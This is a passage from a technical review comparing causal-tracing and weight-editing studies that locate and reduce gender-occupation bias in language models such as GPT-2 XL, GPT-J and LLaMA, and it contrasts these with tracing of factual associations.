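With the absolute gap, the total effect is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, although the preference has reversed. The indirect effect of the site is 0 − 0.30 = −0.30, as if restoring it had reduced the model's gender association. With the signed gap, the total effect is 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60 and the indirect effect is 0 − (−0.30) = 0.30, which is correct because restoring the site recovered half of the lost preference.

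The absolute gap can also credit the wrong site. Suppose restoring another site changes the corrupted probabilities to 0.02 for "she" and 0.42 for "he". This pushes the model further towards "he", but the absolute gap rises from 0.30 to 0.40, as if the site had restored the association of nurses with "she". A site that raises the probability of "he" after any occupation could therefore score highly.

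Reversals are most likely for female-stereotyped occupations, because noise that prevents the model from identifying the occupation may leave it with a general preference for "he". For a male-stereotyped occupation such as mechanic, the same noise would usually reduce the preference for "he" without reversing it. Since about 90 percent of the occupations on Cai and colleagues' list are labelled male, reversals probably affect only a minority of their sentences.

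Two further points can be made in their defence. First, the absolute gap can understate the total effect but can't overstate it. Let $g$ be the signed gap, counted as positive in the direction of the clean preference. Then

$$|g_{\text{clean}}| - |g_{\text{corrupted}}| \;\leq\; g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}$$

because $|g_{\text{corrupted}}|$ is never smaller than $g_{\text{corrupted}}$. The reported total effects of 0.229 and 0.354 are therefore not inflated by lost signs. No such limit applies to the indirect effects, which are what determine the sites. Second, noise on every token may leave so little of the sentence intact that the model gives both pronouns a low probability. The corrupted gap would then be close to zero, with little room for a reversal.

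The measure in *BiasEdit* has the same fault because it takes the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of two sentences. The noise affects only the gender words, so the rest of the sentence can still favour one trait over the other, which makes a reversal easier to imagine. The absolute value does suit the editing method, which aims to make the two sentences equally likely.

Both studies could have kept the sign and still prevented male and female examples from cancelling out by subtracting the probability of the anti-stereotyped option from that of the stereotyped one. They had the labels to do this, since StereoSet marks which version of each sentence is stereotyped and Cai and colleagues' list marks each occupation as male or female. Limisiewicz and colleagues keep the sign and let the regression account for the direction of each stereotype.

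### Probabilities, logits and slopes

Keeping the sign doesn't remove every problem with probabilities. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For two pronouns, this is the logarithm of their probability ratio:

$$\text{logit}(\text{she}) - \text{logit}(\text{he}) = \log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})}$$

Like the ratio that Vig and colleagues used, it stays the same when a component makes both pronouns more likely in equal proportion.

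The measure can also change which token seems to matter. On factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle ones. The table shows the total for the last subject token divided by the total for the middle ones.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

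With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens had the larger combined effect. This weakens Cai and colleagues' emphasis on the last occupation token, but only for occupations with several tokens. It doesn't directly challenge the claim that the effect is in the lower layers. Limisiewicz and colleagues report their lower site for the occupation word as a whole, so their finding depends less on which token is used.

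Measuring probability can also make it harder to find components that work against the measured output. In the "John and Mary" task, replacing the second "John" lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so restoring a harmful component could lower it by at most another 0.03. Zhang and Nanda found only one of the two attention heads known to oppose the right name when they measured probability, but found both when they used the logit difference.

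Cai and colleagues' measure is similarly limited because it uses an absolute gap, which can't fall below zero. A negative indirect effect therefore can't be larger than the corrupted gap. If the noise has already brought that gap close to zero, the trace can't reveal MLPs that counter the stereotype. This may be why only Limisiewicz and colleagues report such MLPs in the last layers. They measure a signed gap in LLaMA, which can go below zero, so they can detect negative effects even when the corrupted gap is small.

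The studies also summarise their effects differently. Cai and colleagues report averages, which include any general preference for "he". Limisiewicz and colleagues separate out that preference, but they name the layers with the "best fit", which may not have the largest effects. If restoring one MLP moved the gap by exactly 0.001 for each point of stereotypical rating, the fit would be perfect but the effect negligible. Restoring another MLP could move the gap by an average of 0.05 per point but give a much worse fit, because the effect varied between occupations with the same rating. Limisiewicz and colleagues probably use "best fit" to mean both a good fit and a large effect per point, so the late site is unlikely to depend on fit quality alone.

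Even within one study, the two ranges given for the late site in LLaMA 7B share only five layers. A difference of a few layers between separate studies is therefore weak evidence that the models work differently.

### Models and sentences

The difference between GPT-J and LLaMA could come from the models themselves. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, each layer runs attention first, and the MLP then uses the result. GPT-J runs the two in parallel, as Zhang and Nanda note, so what attention adds at "because" doesn't reach an MLP until the next layer. A delay of one layer is too small to explain why a late site would disappear, but training or other design choices could explain it. Researchers could test whether the models account for the difference by tracing GPT-J with Limisiewicz and colleagues' prompts, noise and regression.

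The model family seems to matter less for the lower site. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* also points to lower MLPs in later Llama models and Mistral. Part of that work used attribution patching, which relies on gradient-based estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction to these estimates and cautions that patching often behaves almost linearly but remains sensitive to nonlinear effects and design decisions. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* also used direct activation patching, so its result doesn't rest on gradient-based estimates alone.

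The studies may also differ at the final token because they used different sentences. Cai and colleagues probably traced sentences containing gendered words such as "her", which may account for part of the attention effect at that token. Limisiewicz and colleagues used short templates without such words, so their late site is easier to connect with the occupation, but eleven or so templates cover only a narrow range of English. Generated sentences are more varied, which is a reason to take the lower site seriously when it appears with both kinds of prompt.

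### The middle layer in OLMo

None of these differences fully explains layer 18 in OLMo. Token position doesn't explain it, because Ahsan and colleagues patched the name of the medical condition, which plays the same role as "nurse". A wide window doesn't explain it either, because they patched one layer at a time when locating the site.

The most likely explanation is still that they inserted an MLP output from "The patient is Male" instead of restoring the model's own output for the condition. Their map also starts at layer 1, so it leaves out the first MLP, which has a large influence in GPT-2. But the method can detect effects in lower layers, since they used it to find an early site for race.

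The output measure could also have caused a problem, because it tracks the probability of "Male" without subtracting that of "Female". A patch that made both words more likely would raise the score. This probably matters little, because the model has to fill in the patient's gender and these two words should take most of the probability. Ahsan and colleagues also wanted a place to change the patient's gender, and layer 18 worked once they scaled the inserted output.

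The medical prompts are longer and more complicated than the occupation templates. One of them names the condition and then asks for "complete demographic information and past medical history", which puts many tokens between the cue and the answer. Attention may move the gender information through those tokens over several layers. OLMo-7B-Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, unlike GPT-2 or the original LLaMA.

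Running the noise method on OLMo, once with "The nurse laughed because" and once with a medical prompt, would help separate these possibilities. If restoring the model's own MLP outputs pointed to early layers for both prompts, the middle-layer result would come mainly from inserting "Male". If only the medical prompt pointed to layers near 18, the model would probably process gender differently for conditions and occupations.

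## How the occupation sites compare with the sites found for facts

Cai and colleagues took their tracing method from work on facts, and their two-step account of gender closely resembles the one already proposed for facts. If both kinds of association depend on the same layers, the MLPs at "nurse" may be part of a general process that adds whatever a model associates with a word. If occupations depend on lower layers than facts do, something about occupations or pronouns has to explain the difference.

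### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject "Space Needle" corresponds to "nurse", and the correct next word, "Seattle", corresponds to "she". Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts of this kind. To make them, they had GPT-2 XL continue text built from facts and templates in their CounterFact dataset. They kept the cases where the model generated the correct answer before any other capitalised word, and cut the text just before that answer.

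On average, the model gave the correct word a probability of 27.0 percent. Adding noise to the subject's tokens reduced this to about 8.5 percent, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of the probability returned at the most effective layers.

| Restored | Token position | Peak layer | Average indirect effect (points) | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
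| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | – | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Final token | 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

MLPs had about four times the effect of attention at the end of the subject's name, but attention had the larger effect at the end of the prompt. The MLP effect peaked at a relative depth of 0.35 and the attention effect at 0.67.

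From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP in the middle layers receives a representation of the subject and adds properties that the model has memorised about it. In their account, attention in the high layers then copies the accumulated information to the final token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, a difference of a few layers between two peaks means little.

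### Enrichment and extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing parts of the computation instead of restoring values. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should be followed by "Apple".

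Preventing the final token from attending to the subject in a range of neighbouring middle-upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, and the critical layers for those words came earlier. So the final token receives information about the question before information about the subject.

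This test would help to establish how gender information moves from "nurse" to "because". In the facts experiment, information could still have passed through intermediate words in layers below the blocked ones, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. But the size of the drop shows that much of the information goes directly from the subject to the final token.

To find out what the subject's hidden state contains, they converted it into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, treating it as if it came from the last layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They also calculated an *attributes rate*, the share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent.

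Most of the increase depended on early MLPs. When Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at the last subject token to zero, starting in the early layers, the attributes rate at layer 40 fell by about 88 percent. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 percent. They call this first stage *enrichment* because the MLPs add many properties of the subject before the model uses the question to select one.

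The next stage is *extraction*, in which attention at the final token picks out the requested property. In 68.2 percent of the prompts, at least one layer's attention output had the model's eventual answer as its top word. The figure fell to 30.2 percent when the final token could not attend to the subject. Extraction also involves selection, because the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state before attention moved it to the top.

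In this account, unlike the one Meng and colleagues proposed, the important MLPs extend into the early layers, and attention may hold some of the knowledge itself. In 30.2 percent of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights already linked a subject token to the answer. The same could be true of gender. If a head's weights link "nurse" to "she", a strong attention effect at "because" could partly come from those weights, and not only from gender information that MLPs added earlier.

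However, the 88 percent drop does not establish that the early MLPs store the facts. The first MLP in GPT-2 matters whatever the task, so zeroing a block that includes it could disrupt the subject's representation in general. Geva and colleagues also note that the ranking of vocabulary words is least reliable in early layers, although they measured the drop at layer 40.

Poonia and Jain's later results for personas fit the same sequence. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) uses similar analyses to look for the states that matter for factual recall in Mamba, a language model without attention layers. Mamba has to bring information about the subject to the final token in some other way, so extraction by attention heads can describe transformers but not language models in general.

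### The same model traced for facts and occupations

GPT-2 XL allows the closest comparison, because Cai and colleagues tested it with the same noise strength and ten-layer windows as Meng and colleagues.

| | Facts | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 facts the model completes correctly | 1,000 "biased" sentences |
| Tokens with noise | Subject only | Every token |
| Output measure | Probability of the correct word | Absolute gap between "he" and "she" |
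| Average total effect | 0.186 | 0.229 |
| MLPs at the last token of the cue | Peak at layer 17 | "Bottom" layers |
| Attention at the final token | Peak at layer 32 | "Top" layers |
| MLPs in upper layers | Not part of the main result | Some effect, for example at layer 35 |

The two traces share their main features, a strong MLP effect at the last token of the cue word or name and a strong attention effect at the end of the prompt. Cai and colleagues regard their results as supporting the earlier work on facts. The total effects look similar too, but they measure different things, so we can't compare their sizes to tell which association is stronger.

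The MLP site for occupations may be in different layers from the one for facts. Cai and colleagues call theirs "bottom", while Meng and colleagues place theirs in the "middle" layers. But Meng and colleagues also call theirs the "early site", and a window centred on layer 17 starts at layer 13. Without a peak layer for occupations, the two sites could be anywhere from a few layers to about 17 layers apart.

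The difference in noise probably isn't enough to explain a lower site. When Meng and colleagues repeated some of their traces with noise on the token after the subject as well, the effects became somewhat smaller but remained concentrated at the last subject token, where the MLP effect was still pronounced. This is only a partial check, since Cai and colleagues damaged the whole sentence, including the final token.

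The output measure could matter more. To restore "Seattle", the model has to rank one city above all the others. The pronoun gap can recover even if the model has only a rough indication of gender, or only the information that the subject is a person. A lower layer might be enough for that. Tracing the signed pronoun gap and the probability of a factual answer, with noise on the same words, could test this.

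### Layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J

For GPT-J, the apparent contrast between "bottom" and "middle" layers largely disappears. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* describes a trace of 501 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, including a held-MLP test at the last subject token. Holding the MLPs greatly reduced the effect of states in the lower layers, but made less difference after layer 8. The researchers therefore chose layers 3 to 8 for editing facts.

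In GPT-J, Cai and colleagues later edited the same layers as the work on facts, but to reduce gender bias. They call these "bottom" layers, while the work on facts describes its MLPs as "mid-layer".

This match isn't independent evidence that facts and gender share a site. Cai and colleagues based their editing method on the one for facts, and probably adopted its layers too. They also used layers 3 to 8 in the 40-layer LLaMA 13B, although they moved their "middle" and "top" comparison ranges up for that model. If they had chosen the bottom range by tracing each model separately, we would expect it to change too.

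The range of layers chosen for facts isn't precise either. The held-MLP test supports its upper end better than its lower end. If holding the later MLPs matters for a state at layer 3, the important MLPs could be anywhere above that layer. But if it hardly matters for states after layer 8, most of the important MLPs must be at or below roughly layer 8. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports a search over different sets of layers that led to editing facts in layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J.

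Models also differ in where they process the same kind of fact. Layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J are at relative depths of 0.11 to 0.29. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model with 44 layers, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* uses layers 6 to 10, or 0.14 to 0.23. Both ranges lie below the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL, at 0.35. Some of this difference may come from using the held-MLP test in one case and a peak in the other. Even so, comparing occupations in one model with facts in another can make one site appear lower even if occupations and facts use the same layers within each model.

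Limisiewicz and colleagues found their first occupation site in layers 0–5 of LLaMA 7B. These layers are well below layer 17 of GPT-2 XL in relative depth, but they overlap with the layers chosen for facts in GPT-J, so whether the occupation site looks lower depends on the model used for comparison. Tracing facts in LLaMA 7B with the same single-layer restoration would be the best test of whether it is lower.

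### MLPs at the end of the prompt

The other possible difference is at the final token. In LLaMA 7B, Limisiewicz and colleagues found an occupation site there in the MLPs of layers 18–25. For facts, Meng and colleagues found that attention dominates at the final token in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The attention peak for facts in GPT-2 XL is at about the same relative depth as the MLP site in LLaMA 7B, so the results differ more in which component is involved than in depth.

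MLPs at the final token also contribute to factual answers. Geva and colleagues found that in 31.3 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's answer was the top word in at least one MLP output at that token. The figure for attention was more than twice as high, but an MLP effect at the end of the prompt would still not be unique to gender.

These MLPs might matter more for pronouns because the model also has to predict whether a pronoun comes next. After "The nurse laughed because", the next word could be "she", but it could also be "the" or "of". MLPs at "because" might combine the information that the person is probably a woman with the expectation of a pronoun. Facts may involve a similar combination, however, since the final token has to represent both the question and the subject. The difference could just as easily come from the choice of model or from the regression that Limisiewicz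 and colleagues used.

### Why occupations might need fewer layers

If the MLP site for occupations really is lower than the one for facts, several features of the prompts could explain the difference. The evidence for these explanations is mostly indirect, because the tracing studies compared here differ in cue, output and procedure all at once.

**Occupations have shorter names.** "Nurse" is usually one token, while "Space Needle" is several. Attention has to bring in "Space" before an MLP at the end of "Needle" can add facts about the landmark. In GPT-J, restoring attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token had a strong effect, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* interprets as the model assembling the parts of the name. A one-token occupation doesn't need this step.

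Meng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has to assemble names within a layer or two because it has relatively few layers, whereas GPT-2 XL can spread this extra step over more of them. If so, name length could produce a larger difference between facts and occupations in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-J. Name length also matters less for some names. In a prompt about the maker of "Windows Media Player", for instance, they found the decisive MLP effect at "Windows", before the end of the name.

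One could test this explanation within a single dataset by comparing one-token occupations with three-token ones, or fact traces for short names with those for long names. If the peak didn't change with length, assembling the name could not be the main reason for a lower site.

**Occupations are common words.** "Nurse" appears in training data far more often than most names in CounterFact, and a model may need fewer layers to represent familiar words. Geva and colleagues have some evidence for this. They gave the attention layers early-layer representations of the words outside the subject, which are mostly ordinary words such as "is owned by". Attention extracted the answer in only 5 percent of the prompts with the raw embeddings, but in 59 percent with the hidden states after the first layer, not far below the normal 68 percent. Using early-layer representations of the subject reduced extraction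 more overall.

*Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traces the relation in a factual prompt instead of the subject, and edits it in the fifth-layer MLP. This also suggests that common words are ready early, since relations consist mostly of such words. But in both studies the common words specify the question, while "nurse" is the source of the association. The common words might therefore be ready early because of their role in the sentence, not because they are common.

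A transformer's embedding of "nurse" may already contain information about gender, which would leave the MLPs with less to add. According to Cai and colleagues, Caliskan and colleagues found human-like biases in word embeddings, though those embeddings came from simpler models than GPT-2 XL.

Geva and colleagues tested something similar for named entities. Using the best token in each subject's name, they found an average attributes rate of 19.3 percent in GPT-2 XL's embeddings and 28.6 percent in GPT-J's. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in the name lowered the rates to 4.1 and 11.5 percent. So embeddings contain some related information, but much less than the hidden states in later layers. A single-token occupation avoids the loss from averaging, and gender is a much simpler property than most of those on the Wikipedia pages.

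The held-MLP test on occupations counts against a strong version of this explanation, because the bottom-layer states lost their effect without working MLPs above them. It remains possible that the embedding contains a gender signal that early MLPs only need to amplify or convert, which would be a weaker version. The corrupted MLP outputs could also have masked a signal that attention could normally use.

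**The gender measure compares only two words, "he" and "she".** Both are common after "because", so a small amount of information could shift probability from one to the other. CounterFact has 749 different answers, and the model may need many more layers to build a representation specific enough to select one of them, such as "Seattle".

None of the traces above separates this explanation from others. Frequency and the number of possible answers also vary independently. For example, a prompt about which of two rare surnames belongs to a particular person has two possible answers but may require detailed knowledge. An average over prompts with two answers would therefore be informative only if they require similar amounts of knowledge.

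### Common nouns with two possible answers

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) is an intermediate case that combines ordinary nouns with a choice between two outputs. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL had to label short statements, such as "Soil absorbs oil" and "Furnishings make noise", as "True" or "False". The researchers ran causal tracing with noise on the subject, the verb or the object in turn.

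The original models did poorly on this task, and their traces showed no clear causal pattern. After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models on similar statements, clear effects appeared at the subject, the verb and the object. They had expected that a trace might depend on how well a model performs. If the model is close to guessing even on a clean prompt, adding noise can't lower its performance much, so there is little for restoration to recover.

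A prompt can use common nouns and offer only two answers without producing a clear site at the subject alone. To determine whether soil absorbs oil, the model has to combine all three words. The occupation prompts are simpler because "nurse" alone can shift the probabilities of the pronouns. This suggests that whether a clear site appears at the subject depends more on the information needed for the choice than on the number of possible answers.

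The fine-tuning limits how far the result applies to occupations. GPT-2 XL produces a pronoun preference without fine-tuning, while Gupta and colleagues had to fine-tune the models to find a pattern. That training may have created or moved the sites as well as making them easier to detect.

A cleaner comparison would vary the cue and the output separately in one model, while keeping the noise and restoration the same. The novelist George Eliot is a useful example because her gender isn't apparent from either half of her name.

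| Cue | Pronoun as output | Other word as output |
|---|---|---|
| Common noun | "The nurse laughed because" → "she" | "The nurse works in a" → "hospital" |
| Person's name | "George Eliot laughed because" → "she" | "George Eliot wrote the novel" → "Middlemarch" |

If both nurse prompts had a lower site than both Eliot prompts, the likely reason would be the length or familiarity of the cue. If both pronoun prompts had a lower site than the other two, the choice of output would matter more. If only the prompt combining "nurse" and "she" had a lower site, it would be more plausible that the site is lower because gender is already partly present in the embedding of "nurse".

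## Whether editing the traced layers confirms the tracing

Causal tracing changes a model's activations during a single run but not its weights. Several groups that traced gender associations also edited the weights, and Cai and colleagues present their edit as proof of their tracing result. The argument is that if the MLPs at a site produce the association between "nurse" and "she", changing their weights should remove the association, and should do so better than the same change elsewhere.

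This argument needs a comparison with other layers, because an edit that works at the traced layers might have worked at other layers too. Hase and colleagues note that many researchers check a localization result by editing the identified component. This check doesn't show whether the component was necessary for the change, whether it was the best place to edit, or whether edits work better where the traced effect is stronger.

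### An edit keyed to the occupation word

Cai and colleagues edit the second of the two matrices in an MLP. They treat this matrix, $W$, as a memory that turns an input (the key) into an output (the value). Their method has three steps:

1. They record the input to $W$ at the last occupation token, averaged over versions of the sentence with different text in front. This is the occupation's key.

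2. They search for an MLP output at that token that would make "he" and "she" equally likely without changing their combined probability. If "she" has a probability of 0.50 and "he" 0.10, for example, the target is 0.30 for each. This output is the new value.

3. They change $W$ so that the occupation keys produce the new values, while inputs from ordinary text still produce roughly their old outputs.

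The third step is a least-squares problem. Let the columns of $E$ be the occupation keys, those of $V^*$ the new values, and those of $P$ the inputs from ordinary text, whose statistics Cai and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia. They choose the new matrix $\hat{W}$ to minimise

$$\|\hat{W}E - V^*\|^2 + \|\hat{W}P - WP\|^2$$

and the change to the weights is

$$\Delta = (V^* - WE)\,E^T\,(EE^T + PP^T)^{-1}$$

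The first bracket is the difference between the desired outputs and the matrix's current outputs. The last factor keeps the change small for inputs that are common in ordinary text.

They computed the keys and values from the 5,980 sentences the model generated, and spread the change over six neighbouring layers. The main edit changed layers 3 to 8. For comparison, they repeated it in a middle and a top range of layers in GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B.

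### Bottom, middle and top layers

The table shows the absolute gap between "he" and "she" in percentage points. The professions dataset combines the 299 occupations with the 17 templates from Vig and colleagues. WinoGender, like WinoBias, contains sentences that mention two people and refer to one of them with a pronoun.

| Model | Dataset | Unedited | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
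| GPT-J | Professions | 23.38 | 7.48 | 12.80 | 23.13 |
| GPT-J | WinoGender | 12.30 | 5.20 | 13.56 | 21.04 |
| GPT-J | WinoBias | 19.87 | 9.06 | 12.88 | 28.10 |
| LLaMA 7B | Professions | 23.96 | 5.69 | 12.31 | 18.04 |
| LLaMA 7B | WinoGender | 11.25 | 5.81 | 10.30 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA 7B | WinoBias | 19.24 | 6.25 | 10.80 | 21.39 |
| LLaMA 13B | Professions | 25.50 | 9.80 | 10.57 | 13.54 |
| LLaMA 13B | WinoGender | 12.96 | 6.29 | 10.68 | 23.68 |
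| LLaMA 13B | WinoBias | 19.24 | 9.64 | 11.76 | 29.24 |

Editing the bottom layers leaves the smallest gap in every row. On the professions dataset, it removes 76 percent of the gap in LLaMA 7B, compared with 49 percent for the middle layers and 25 percent for the top layers. In LLaMA 13B, the figures are 62, 59 and 47 percent, so the choice of layers mattered much less.

In LLaMA 7B, part of the improvement from the bottom edit comes from making both pronouns less likely. Their combined probability on the professions dataset fell from 32.15 to 23.43 percent after that edit, but hardly changed after the middle one. If the gap between the pronouns had shrunk only in proportion to their combined probability, it would still be about 17.5 points. It fell to 5.69, so most of the reduction comes from a better balance between them.

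These results are limited evidence for the trace. Cai and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but report edits only for GPT-J and four other models, so only GPT-J has both a trace and a reported edit. They also tested mainly on the occupations they had edited. The gap fell by about a third for ten neutral occupations outside the edit, compared with about two thirds for the edited ones. The drop for neutral occupations suggests that the edit also reduces the general preference for "he".

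The comparison of side effects may also contain a copying error. On all seven of their tests of general ability, Cai and colleagues report the same scores, to two decimal places, for GPT-J after the middle edit as for the unedited model. An edit that almost halves the pronoun gap is unlikely to leave every score unchanged.

### Why the weak top-layer edits don't rule out a late site

The top-layer edits failed on most tests and increased the gap on WinoGender and WinoBias in all three models. These edits target the occupation word, whereas the late site that Limisiewicz and colleagues traced in LLaMA is at the final token, so the failures don't contradict that tracing or show that upper MLPs have little to do with gender.

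By the top layers, attention may already have moved the gender information from "nurse" to "because", so changing the MLP output at "nurse" may come too late. In GPT-J, Cai and colleagues computed the new value for the top edit at layer 26. If they number the 28 layers from 0, only one layer remains in which attention can carry that value to the final token. Almost any association would be hard to change from layer 26, regardless of where the model produces it.

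The edit is also designed to have little effect at the late site, "because". The MLP applies the same edited matrix there, but the input differs from the key for "nurse", and the second term of the least-squares problem keeps outputs for other inputs close to their old values. Testing the late site would require computing the keys and values at "because".

The increases on WinoGender and WinoBias may come from the same difficulty. Changing the pronoun through a single layer of attention may require an extreme output at the occupation word. The search tuned that output on generated sentences, and its effect could be quite different in sentences with another structure.

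The comparison between the bottom and middle layers is more informative, since attention in many layers can still act on a change made in the middle. But a change in layer 8 is followed by more layers of attention than one in layer 18, which is an advantage for any edit. A control edit could teach the model something it doesn't already associate with occupations, for example that "yesterday" follows "The nurse laughed". If the bottom layers were also the best place for that edit, their advantage for gender would be weak evidence of where the stereotype comes from.

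### A projection keyed to the end of the prompt

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited the late site instead. Their method, DAMA, deletes certain directions from an MLP's output. If an output had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the first encoded gender, deleting that direction would leave (0, 4).

To find these directions, they record MLP activity at the last token of prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because". For each prompt, they also search for the MLP outputs that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they". A statistical method called partial least squares then identifies the directions in the MLP's normal output that vary most closely with these gendered outputs. If $P_c$ is the projection onto those directions and $W$ the MLP's second matrix, the edited matrix is

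$$W' = (I - P_c)\,W$$

The directions come from the final token, but the edited matrix acts at every position. Unlike the least-squares edit, this edit has no term that limits the change to particular inputs.

The table shows the two regression slopes for the test professions and the WinoBias accuracy gap, in percentage points, between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it.

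| Model | Layers edited | Directions removed | Stereotypical slope | Definitional slope | WinoBias difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 21–29 | 256 of 4,096 | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 40.3 → 31.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 26–36 | 512 of 5,120 | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 35.7 → 31.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 39–55 | 1,024 of 6,656 | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 36.0 → 26.7 |
| LLaMA 65B | 52–71 | 2,048 of 8,192 | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 35.7 → 27.2 |

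In the 7B model, the stereotypical slope almost disappears, even for professions not used in the edit. So an edit in the upper layers can generalise to new professions, as Limisiewicz and colleagues expected. But they report no edit of layers 0–5, so we can't tell whether editing those layers would have generalised less.

The edit has a much weaker effect in the larger models. In LLaMA 65B, removing a quarter of the directions in each of 20 layers reduced the stereotypical slope by only about a quarter, although tracing found similar sites at every model size. In the larger models, the occupation may also influence the pronoun through parts of the network that the edit didn't change. The weaker effect could also come from poorly chosen settings, because Limisiewicz and colleagues searched only coarsely for good ones in these models.

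Most of the WinoBias difference remains, even in the 7B model. The MLPs in layers 21–29 may matter much more for predicting a pronoun than for working out whom it refers to.

The edit also made pronouns less likely in general. After "The nurse laughed because", the probability of "she" fell from 39 to 5 percent while that of "he" rose from 4 to 5 percent. The two pronouns are now equally likely, but their combined probability fell from 43 to 10 percent. Some of the fall in the slopes must come from this drop, since the gap between their probabilities can't be large when both pronouns are unlikely.

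### The same layers with other methods

Limisiewicz and colleagues tried two methods besides DAMA on LLaMA 7B, in nine layers that they say were selected by causal tracing. MEMIT, the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that Cai and colleagues adapted, lowered the stereotypical slope only from 0.235 to 0.209. LoRA, which trains a small correction to each matrix, lowered it to 0.144 but raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 26.1 to 51.1, while DAMA raised perplexity only to 28.9.

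Editing a traced site can remove almost all of the association or almost none of it, depending on the method. If the researchers had tried only MEMIT, they might have concluded that the trace was wrong.

Limisiewicz and colleagues think MEMIT failed because it changes the output only for the keys it is given, and those keys came from professions that were not in the test. This would fit the weaker effect that Cai and colleagues found for occupations outside their edit. The MEMIT baseline may also have failed because it used keys from the occupation word, as MEMIT normally does for the subject of a fact. In layers this high, that choice would have caused the same problem as in Cai and colleagues' top-layer edits. Limisiewicz and colleagues do not specify which token they used.

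One editing result matches a specific finding from the trace of LLaMA 7B, where the MLPs in the last layers slightly counteracted the stereotype. When Limisiewicz and colleagues extended DAMA to the last two layers, both bias and perplexity got worse, as one would expect if the edit had removed a useful correction. This is better evidence for the trace than the success of the main edit, because the direction of the effect could be predicted from the trace and a general tendency for upper layers to be easy to edit would not explain it. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz and colleagues again recommend leaving out the top two layers, this time in Llama 2 13B.

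### What happens to definitional gender

Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the mid-upper layers partly because these seemed to carry less definitional gender than the lower ones. If stereotypical and definitional gender were well separated there, an edit should be able to remove the stereotype while keeping "he" as the likely pronoun for a king or a boy.

In LLaMA 7B, the edit reduced the definitional slope by 88 percent. The probability of "he" after "The boy stayed up because" dropped from 54 to 18 percent. In all four models, the definitional slope fell by more than the stereotypical one in absolute terms, and its percentage drop was at least four fifths as large, so the edit barely distinguishes between the two.

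This weakens the reason for choosing these layers, but the method may be as responsible for the result as the choice of layers. DAMA searches for directions that separate "he", "she" and "they", and a model probably needs many of the same directions to choose "he" after "boy". The LoRA baseline separated the two kinds of gender better, removing 39 percent of the stereotypical slope but only 18 percent of the definitional one. Editing the lower layers and measuring both slopes would show whether the choice of layers matters here. Cai and colleagues do not report how their edit affects words with a definitional gender.

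*Dual Debiasing* attempts to solve this problem within the same layers. Limisiewicz and colleagues first replaced partial least squares with LEACE, a method that removes all linear correlation with a signal while changing the output as little as possible. LEACE also automatically determines how many directions to remove. They then kept the few directions most useful for definitional gender and removed the rest.

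They prove that removing the stereotype would leave definitional gender intact if the two signals occupied perpendicular directions and were independent of each other given the model's output. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold in a real model, so they use an adjustable threshold to decide which directions to keep. The table shows how much of each slope remained with the original method and with the dual method.

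| Model | Original: stereotypical | Original: definitional | Dual: stereotypical | Dual: definitional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 66% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41% | 50% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26% | 27% | 53% | 63% |

In Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, the dual method keeps more definitional gender, but also more of the stereotype. In Llama 2 7B, it keeps slightly less of both. Ideally, a method would keep a much higher percentage of definitional gender than of the stereotype in the same model. The dual method widens this difference from 1 point to 10 in Llama 3 8B and from 9 points to 15 in Llama 2 13B, but barely changes it in Llama 2 7B. It therefore separates the two signals better in two of the three models, though a large part of them remains entangled.

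### Editing far from the traced layers

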